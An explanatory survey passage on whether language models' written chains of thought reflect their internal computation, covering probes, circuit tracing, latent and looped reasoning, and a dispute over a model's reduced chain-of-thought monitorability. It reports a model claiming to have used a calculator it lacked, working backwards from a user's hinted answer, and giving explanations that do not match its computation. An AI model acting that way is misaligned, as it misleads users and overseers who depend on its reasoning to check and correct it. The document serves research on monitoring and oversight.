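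Whether the training made chains more faithful is less certain. In the programming test, the chains had more influence on the outcome and agreed with the programs more often. Among the shortened chains on GPQA, the share with at least one passage that clearly shifted the probability of the final answer rose from 37.4% to at most 41.9%, with overlapping margins of error. On three sets of harmful requests, the chains' measured influence did not increase, but they became better predictors of whether the response would be safe. Anwar and colleagues attribute the better prediction to fewer cases in which the model wrote a plan to comply in its chain and then did not comply in its answer.

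## Evidence from inside the network

To find out how a network reached its answer, researchers examine its activations, the vectors of numbers that the layers compute for each token.

### Probes and circuits

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. To build one that predicts the network's answers, researchers run the network on many questions and record each answer, along with the activations at a chosen point, such as the last token before the reasoning starts. They fit the probe to this data and test it on new questions. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about the coming answer, but the network may not use that information. Similarly, engine noise indicates a car's speed, but muffling the engine would not slow the car. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can change the activations and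 see whether the output changes. They often do this by steering, which means pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associates with a particular answer.

Circuit tracing follows a computation from the prompt to the next token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a replacement model that approximates the original but is built from 30 million "features", many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthen or weaken others and which promote the output. Because the graph describes the replacement, which is an imperfect copy, they also suppressed or swapped features in Claude itself to check that its output changed as the graph predicted.

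### Four calculations in one model

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer 36 + 59 without writing any working. The graph for this sum shows two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, as features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out only the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

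When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to do them through whatever changes to its weights gave right answers. The model gave this explanation after it had answered 95, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A model that wrote out the carrying before answering might well use it, as the scratchpad models did.

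The last-digit features also work outside arithmetic problems. They are active when the model completes the date in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

The other three calculations were steps in a chain of thought. One required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows the model computing the square root of 64, so the written step matches what the network did.

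Another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. It gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, but the method could have missed one.

In the last case, the model had to find the same cosine, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model would next multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so a reader might have taken the step for a rough but honest calculation. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain ended at the new one. In the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

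The backwards calculation shows where a written step came from, whereas a behavioural hint test can only suggest it. But the evidence covers only a handful of prompts and one model from 2024. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. The graphs do not show how attention selects earlier tokens, so they cannot show why the model used the hint.

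### Recall questions and hard science

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a reasoning model's final answer from the beginning of its chain. A probe predicted the answer from the model's activations. Forced answering cut the chain short and made the model answer at once. A monitor, another language model, read only the text and reported whether the text had indicated an answer yet. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model is writing as though the question were open when its activations already point to the answer. The researchers call this performative reasoning.

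The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured performativity as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the monitor's did. A score of zero means that the answer became readable from the text at the same rate as from the activations.

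| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for R1 than for GPT-OSS, and it also depends on the model's ability. On the same MMLU questions, the probe's accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's chains started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain.

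In 215 of 522 MMLU chains from R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. In one of these chains, for a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed.

By contrast, on a question about the programming language Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that would have been right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the chain turned to how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Even a 90% reading can therefore reflect a guess that the model later revises.

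Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the chains that were confident throughout and 4.5% in the others. They conclude that such steps reflect real uncertainty. The difference supports this on average, but such steps were still almost half as frequent in confident chains as in the others. Their timing was also inconsistent. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction, while for GPT-OSS such steps tended to come before one.

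### The jump to a final answer

An answer can also settle partway through a chain that the model needed to answer correctly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning. They then forced an answer after every sentence of the remaining chains. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In chains from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

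The jump came after 13 to 23% of the tokens in chains from a Gemma 4 model and 43 to 68% in chains from gpt-oss-20b. Its position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. The studies used different questions, so this does not necessarily contradict the contrast between MMLU and GPQA. Many of the recall questions that R1 could answer at once are of a kind that Scalena and colleagues left out.

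Before the jump, gpt-oss-20b often assigned a fairly high probability to a different answer, which it later dropped. These temporary answers had an average probability of 0.69. Chains that contained them averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer. Separate chains for the same problem also tended to pass through the same temporary answers.

The researchers call the text after the jump "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on the 2025 AIME and forced the model to answer again. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

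| Share of numbers changed | Changed up to the jump, later text removed | Changed after the jump, earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because the model in the right-hand column could still read the sentences that had led it to the answer. Even so, changing half the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the later text can matter. Much of it is rechecking. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but it might have changed the answer if there had been a mistake. Scalena and colleagues caution against treating these steps as useless.

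Stopping the reasoning early shows how much the later text adds. When R1 stopped as soon as the probe reached a set level of confidence, it kept 97% of its accuracy with 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and 50% fewer on GPQA. Stopping with Scalena and colleagues' probe kept 98% of full accuracy on MATH-500 with 26% fewer tokens, or 89% with 39% fewer. On a set of logic puzzles, stopping early reduced accuracy from 97% to 86%.

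### Changing the activations

Neither of these studies changed the activations, so they could not show whether the network uses the information the probes found. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether it does in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, none of them a reasoning model. They placed the probe at the colon after "Let's think step by step", before the model had written anything. Each question had two possible answers.

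Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The accuracies below are averages over the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC, lowest to highest | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
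| Judging sentences about sport | 0.81–0.96 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

On tasks where writing out steps did not help, the probe could predict the model's answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any steps. It did much worse on logical deduction. The sport questions fell in between. The probe could usually predict the answer in advance, but writing steps still raised accuracy by about nine points. A probe can be right most of the time and still miss the cases in which reasoning changes the answer.

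Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction while they wrote. This reversed the answer often, and more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. The reasoning changed as well. Asked about a sentence on the footballer Lionel Messi, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that Messi was a basketball player. In other cases the premises stayed true, but the conclusion did not follow from them. The researchers argue that in these cases the answer bypassed the written reasoning.

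Two details weaken that argument. The steering continued while the model generated its final answer, so it could have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". And in a sample of 200 reversed answers, a judge model classified 108 chains as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, which suggests that the steering often damaged the reasoning in general.

The same study also shows that the chain's text can override an answer the probe could predict in advance, even when the model does not need the chain to reach that answer. On the anachronism questions, replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed only 2 to 14% of answers, but replacing it with a misleading chain changed 52 to 78%.

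The results did not hold for gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested. Its early answers were harder to decode on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect on all four tasks. The researchers suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write, though a different kind of intervention might have worked.

A small model trained from scratch gives a clearer case of information that researchers can read but not use to improve the output. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter network on a number puzzle. For example, it has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. A training example shows an abandoned attempt, 6 × 75 = 450, followed by a solution, 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. A program can check every position, so the researchers knew at each step whether the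 target could still be reached.

Probes predicted better than chance early in the chain whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUC rose to about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the network along the directions the probes had found, the average difference between successful and failed chains, and directions optimised to make correct answers more likely. None consistently improved the reasoning. The signal of success may only reflect work already done, in which case strengthening it would not supply the missing arithmetic. The network might also use the information in a form that steering along a single direction cannot change.

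Wang and Xu found a similar difference in pretrained models. Their classifier scored correct chains higher on average than incorrect ones, even partway through. On GSM8K, steering Mistral towards activations typical of step-by-step text raised its accuracy by less than four percentage points. Choosing among branches by the classifier's scores helped far more.

Changing a step can also have little effect because the chain is redundant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a single step, or replacing its activations with averages from unrelated chains, rarely made a meaningful difference, probably because the model could recover the answer from other steps. A probe used late in a chain may also detect something other than a settled answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates information about the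 final answer from information about what the model is about to write. Its steering attempt failed a check on the method, so that attempt is not evidence against Cox and colleagues' results.

### Whether later steps matter less

If answers settle before the chain ends, the influence of the steps should fade. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's margin fell. The margin $M$ is the score of the correct answer minus that of its closest rival, and the measure is

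$$100\times\frac{M_{\text{original}}-M_{\text{altered}}}{|M_{\text{original}}|}.$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the value is 75. A negative value means the model became more confident in the correct answer after the change.

Ye and colleagues define the "reasoning horizon" as the step where an alteration does the most damage, and place it at 70 to 85% of the way through the chain. Their individual results vary more than that:

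| Task | Steps in chain | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Artificial logic problems | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

On the logic problems, the last step had the largest effect in two of the three models, so there were no later steps whose influence could fade. As the researchers acknowledge, the design also can't distinguish whether altering a step has little effect because the model ignores it or because the earlier steps already contain enough to answer.

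Gemma's results are more informative about the difference between holding information and using it. It answered 99% of the logic problems correctly, but its average score on the measure was −52.5, meaning that on average it was more confident after the altered chains than after the correct ones. On the bracket task, a probe could read the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, but the model answered none of the problems correctly. Ye and colleagues conclude that the network represented the state but could not turn it into an answer. The output format might also explain the zero accuracy, since guessing among a few kinds of bracket should sometimes succeed.

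A late peak may also depend on where the chain states its answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished solutions to GSM8K problems and altered different parts. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, altering the last third reduced accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points after Garcia removed the line that stated the answer. In artificial problems whose chains did not restate the answer at the end, the first third mattered most.

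When a solution had correct working but stated a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30% of cases and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. Garcia also found that models writing their own chains settled on an answer early in less than 5% of cases. A model's response to a finished solution is therefore poor evidence of when it settles on an answer in its own chain.

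*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found different results with a model that answered questions with the help of a written rationale. Accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the researchers cut more of the rationale from the end, so the evidence does not support a fixed point after which steps stop mattering. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little difference.

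### What is left for later steps to decide

In the probabilistic account, the question is how much the probability of an answer can still change. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model will end with a particular answer, given the question and the first $k$ steps. Like the potential of a partial chain, $p_k$ averages out to its starting value $p_0$. If $p_0=0.95$, only 5% of chains end differently, and the chance that $p_k$ ever falls to 0.5 or below is at most

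$$\frac{1-0.95}{1-0.5}=0.10.$$

If $p_0=0.6$, the same limit is 0.80. When an answer is almost certain before the first step, the later draws have little effect on it.

Boppana and colleagues' probe estimates something close to $p_k$, because it was trained to predict the final answer from partial chains and its confidence closely matched its accuracy. Forced answering measures only the answer the model would give if it stopped reasoning at that point, which may be a guess on a hard problem.

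However, $p_0$ can be high even when the model needs the steps. In the task of shuffling five objects, a network that writes every line correctly will almost certainly reach the right order, so $p_0$ is close to 1 and random draws have little influence on the answer. But for a long enough list, a network of fixed depth probably cannot work out the order before it starts writing, so a probe at the first token would not find it. On many of R1's recall questions, where random draws also had little influence, the probe could find the answer before the chain began, so the model could have skipped the steps.

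## Reasoning that is not written down

A question with several steps that depend on one another is harder to answer directly than a recall question. Without writing out a chain of thought, a model has to carry out every step inside its layers, which researchers call latent reasoning.

### Two facts in one pass

A two-hop question joins two facts, as in "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues traced this question through Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped make "Austin" a more likely answer. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using a middle step that it never wrote. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so part of the answer came from association.

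Models do much worse when nothing in their training connects the two facts. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models could combine them in a chain of thought, but their answers without one were no better than chance. They could answer without a chain of thought if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. In later experiments, models could also do so when one fact was invented and the other was a real fact from pretraining.

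The order of the layers may explain some of these failures. If a network works out "Texas" only in a late layer, the layers that could look up the capital may have already run. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) tested this by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the network continue. For more than half of the questions that some models had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. The researchers searched over many pairs of layers, so the result shows that the network could often complete the missing step with the right copy, not that it could find the right pair by itself.

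### How long a task a direct answer can cover

Latent reasoning can also be measured by how long people would take to solve the problems a model can solve without a chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, applied METR's 50% time horizon to direct answers on fairly easy mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every nine months. A language model estimated the human times.

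The UK AI Security Institute made a similar estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The estimate was about 30 minutes, according to the forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, whose author had expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability. The institute warned that the figure may be too high because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also had little time for testing. OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test.

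A network with a 30-minute horizon may recognise a type of problem that a person would have to work out, or do in parallel what a person does in sequence, so it does not necessarily perform half an hour of human steps one after another. Astra still writes down harder mathematics. In one of OpenAI's tests, it had to solve a mathematics problem while working on something else, and a monitor that could read its chain of thought and actions always found signs of the extra problem.

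### Better prediction and direct answers

In November 2026, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that lower perplexity in the pretrained model and some architectural changes make models better at answering without a chain of thought.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $n$ tokens, its logarithm is

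$$\ln(\text{perplexity})=-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln P(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}).$$

If the model gives every correct token a probability of ¼, the perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI has published this measure for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, using text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

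A model can predict some text well only if it can calculate without writing out the steps. For example, a file of program tests may give a function's expected output without showing how to reach it, so the network has to work out the output from the code within its layers. Pretraining rewards it for doing so. This is a plausible reason for the link with perplexity, though models with lower perplexity also tend to differ in size, data and design.

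The forum user draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the ability of its fine-tuned versions to answer without a chain. Draganover asks all leading developers to publish both figures for their models, and also argues that architecture can add to the effect. Some designs deliberately move steps out of the text.

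### Feeding back a vector

Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the token that normally carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. The model reads the question, computes a vector at the last position, and takes that vector directly as its next input. After a set number of rounds, it returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

In the apple problem, the network would turn the question into a vector that might represent 3 apples with 6 still to add. The next pass would start from that vector. No decoder picks a token between the two passes, so the same question always leads to the same series of vectors.

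Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way in stages. The model first learned from complete written solutions, and then vectors gradually replaced the written steps, starting from the beginning. These are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of artificial logic problems that require finding a path through a graph:

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |
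| Written chain | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Continuous chain | 34.1 | 97.0 |

The vectors beat written steps on the graph problems and lost to them on arithmetic, while using far fewer passes on both.

In *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that methods like Coconut mostly compress blocks of tokens, and that a fixed rule for getting from one vector to the next is poorly suited to problems with several good solutions. Their design, MarCos, which first circulated in 2025, gives each reasoning step a continuous state and makes the move between states random.

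One part of MarCos turns the question into a set of vectors $x$. A second part, the thinking layer, updates a group of vectors $z_k$ that represents the current thought. Before each update, a small network $g$ reads the question and the current thought and produces the mean and spread of a bell curve. The software draws random numbers $R_k$ from it, and the thinking layer $F$ computes the next thought:

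$$(\mu_k,\sigma_k)=g(z_{k-1},x),\qquad R_k\sim\mathcal N(\mu_k,\sigma_k),\qquad z_k=F(z_{k-1},x,R_k).$$

Given the question, each thought depends only on the one before it, so the thoughts form a Markov chain by construction, unlike written steps. A third part can translate each thought into a sentence, but the sentences are not fed back, so deleting or rewriting them cannot change the answer. A user who wants only the answer can skip them.

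One of the researchers' artificial tasks illustrates making one random draw per step. It starts from ten digits, such as 7 9 8 5 7 4 1 3 6 2. At each step the model picks a random digit and adds it to all ten numbers, so adding 5 gives 12 14 13 10 12 9 6 8 11 7. A model that writes this line token by token fixes the digit as 5 when it writes "12", and has to infer the digit again for every later number. MarCos can choose the digit in $R_k$ and then update all ten numbers together.

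Training is harder, because the probability of a written solution now requires a sum over every possible value of the random numbers. Liu and colleagues use an encoder that reads the correct sentence $y_k$ and proposes suitable values of $R_k$. They then maximise a lower bound on the log-probability of the sentence:

$$\mathbb E_{R_k\sim q(R_k\mid y_k)}\bigl[\ln P(y_k\mid z_{k-1},x,R_k)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(R_k\mid y_k)\,\|\,p(R_k\mid z_{k-1},x)\bigr).$$

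The first term rewards the model for reproducing the sentence, and the second penalises the encoder for proposing values that $g$ would not have predicted without seeing it. An encoder that sees the solution could copy it into $R_k$, much as the sampler in Phan and colleagues' experiment inserted the known answer at the end of its chain. Liu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes most of the random numbers towards zero.

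MarCos reportedly improved accuracy on GSM8K by 4.7% over written chains and ran up to 15.7 times faster. The tests covered artificial tasks and primary-school arithmetic, so it is unclear how well such a short state would work for a proof or a large program.

### Several partial solutions at once

A vector can mix several options instead of committing the text to one, as a token does. CoT2, a successor to Coconut, explicitly builds such a mixture by feeding back a weighted average of the vectors for several tokens. The theory papers use graph search to illustrate the possible benefit.

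Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B and C, from B to D, from C to E, and from E to F, and a model is asked whether F can be reached from A. If the model writes out a chain starting at A, it has to name B or C next. If it picks each half the time, half of its chains go to B and then D, where the road ends, and it has to return to A and try C.

Now give each place its own vector, such as $u_A$ or $u_B$, with all of them at right angles to one another. The state can then be a sum, which each step extends along every outgoing road:

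$$\begin{aligned}
h_0&=u_A\\
h_1&=u_A+u_B+u_C\\
h_2&=u_A+u_B+u_C+u_D+u_E\\
h_3&=u_A+u_B+u_C+u_D+u_E+u_F
\end{aligned}$$

To check whether F is in the set, the network takes the dot product of the state and $u_F$, which is zero for $h_2$ and positive for $h_3$. The search takes three steps, without guessing or backtracking.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can search this way. It needs at most as many steps as the graph's diameter, which is the longest of the shortest routes between its points. The best known method for a fixed-depth network that writes tokens takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of points. A faster method that writes tokens may exist, so this comparison doesn't prove that text must be slower. The vectors also have limited room, because a list of 1,000 numbers allows only 1,000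 directions at right angles to one another, and the directions in any larger set have to overlap.

Small trained models do seem to learn something like this. Zhu and colleagues found that vectors in a model trained on graph problems encoded several places at the edge of the search, although its training did not direct it to follow more than one route. Hao and colleagues translated Coconut's vectors into probabilities for the next written step and found that the probability was spread over several options early in the search and over fewer later. Liu and colleagues also report parallel reasoning on their artificial tasks. All of these models were trained on problems where parallel search helps, and Coconut's lower score on GSM8K suggests that the advantage does not extend to every kind of reasoning.

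### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer adds steps before the model produces a token. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers convert the text into vectors $e$. A block of four layers then updates a state $s$ again and again, reading $e$ each time, and two final layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token:

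$$s_0\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),\qquad s_i=\mathrm{Block}(e,s_{i-1}),\qquad P(\text{next token})=\mathrm{Output}(s_r).$$

During training, the number of rounds $r$ varied around an average of 32. With 32 rounds, a calculation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight. A user can choose more rounds for a harder problem.

Unusually, this design sets the initial state to random noise. The rounds that follow involve no further random draws, and the researchers found that different starting noise usually led to much the same result. The decoder then picks a token as in any other model, and the loop restarts for the next token.

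A looped model runs the same layers repeatedly, so if the first round produces "Texas", the second can look up its capital. Biran and colleagues had to arrange this second pass by hand. The idea of looping goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. ByteDance's Ouro models, from 2025, also learn when to stop looping. With 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, they matched conventional models of up to 12 billion on many benchmarks, apparently because they used their knowledge better, not because they stored more of it.

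The designs differ most in where chance enters:

| Design | What goes in | What repeats | What comes out | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | The text so far | The whole network, for each token | The next token | One per token |
| Coconut | The question and earlier vectors | The whole network, for each vector | A vector, and finally an answer in tokens | None before the answer |
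| MarCos | The question and the current thought | The thinking layer | The next thought, and a sentence if wanted | One set of numbers per thought |
| Geiping and colleagues' loop | The text so far and a noisy state | A block of four layers | The next token | The starting noise, then one per token |

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These designs were mostly a research topic until September 2026. Two days before OpenAI released Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping, citing a person with knowledge of its development. It also reported that the technique would make less of the thinking visible in Astra and similar models.

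Several safety researchers reacted with alarm. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the technique "potentially reckless". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026, in *Fortune*) reported that several of the critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had warned of the loss of readable reasoning a year before. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, co-wrote that paper.

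Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This depth is the longest series of operations between the input text and the next output token. Pachocki expected reading chains of thought to become less useful, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*, published a few days later, lists three such reasons, including the effect of better pretraining on direct answers.

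OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, but *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) puts leading models at around 100, about the same as GPT-3. If GPT-4 had 100, Pachocki's limit would allow Astra 200 layers of computation per token. A calculation could then run through 200,000 layers over a chain of 1,000 tokens, so nearly all of the available depth would still come from writing tokens. Some critics softened their view after the reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report "very bad if true", described the increase as minor.

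The number of layers in a network is a poor guide to how much each one contributes. Vegesna and Dahal define computational depth as the number of layers that influence the prediction. To estimate it, they convert the vectors after every layer into next-token probabilities and find the layer after which these stay close to the final probabilities. If the prediction of a 100-layer network settles at layer 60, the estimate is 60. Two networks with the same number of layers can therefore do different amounts of useful work in a pass, so we cannot tell from Pachocki's figure how much more Astra does than GPT-4.

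In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) rejected the idea that looping explains Astra's shorter chains. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) summarised Raschka's view as being that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. Within OpenAI's previous family of models, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded from this that Sol had hidden reasoning.

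That argument works well for length but less well for the 30-minute estimate, which concerns problems solved with no chain at all. Better pretraining, looping, or problems leaked into the training data could explain that result. OpenAI's own study from November found that some architectural changes improve direct answers, so the architecture cannot be ruled out in general. This is compatible with Pachocki's reply, which was about how much the architecture mattered in Astra.

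OpenAI has confirmed less than much of the debate assumed. Pachocki stated the limit on depth, and Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had restricted its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. The company also acknowledged in Astra's system card, a published safety report, that Astra's chains of thought reveal less than those of earlier models. Critics and The Information's source claim that looping caused this, while OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline mainly to greater ability. Whatever the cause, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening.

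### Steps that nobody samples

The product formula for tokens still holds exactly for a looped model that writes a chain, but each factor contains more computation, none of which appears in the text. The formula leaves out the steps between "Dallas" and "Austin" whether the network goes through 100 different layers or the same four layers 25 times.

Continuous chains change the formula itself. In Coconut, the question fixes every vector $h_1,\dots,h_K$, so the sum over possible thoughts shrinks to a single term:

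$$P(A\mid Q)=P(A\mid Q,h_1,\dots,h_K).$$

Running the model a hundred times would repeat the same reasoning a hundred times, and a vote could average out only the randomness in the written answer. In MarCos there is again something to average over, but it consists of the random numbers that steer each thought:

$$P(A\mid Q)=\int P(A\mid Q,R_1,\dots,R_K)\,p(R_1,\dots,R_K\mid Q)\,dR_1\cdots dR_K.$$

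A chain of random texts therefore describes only part of what such models do. It describes the tokens they write, but the steps in between are either fixed by the question or random vectors rather than words. Resampling a Coconut chain at one of its vectors would produce the same vector every time, so a researcher would have to alter the vector directly to measure that step's influence.
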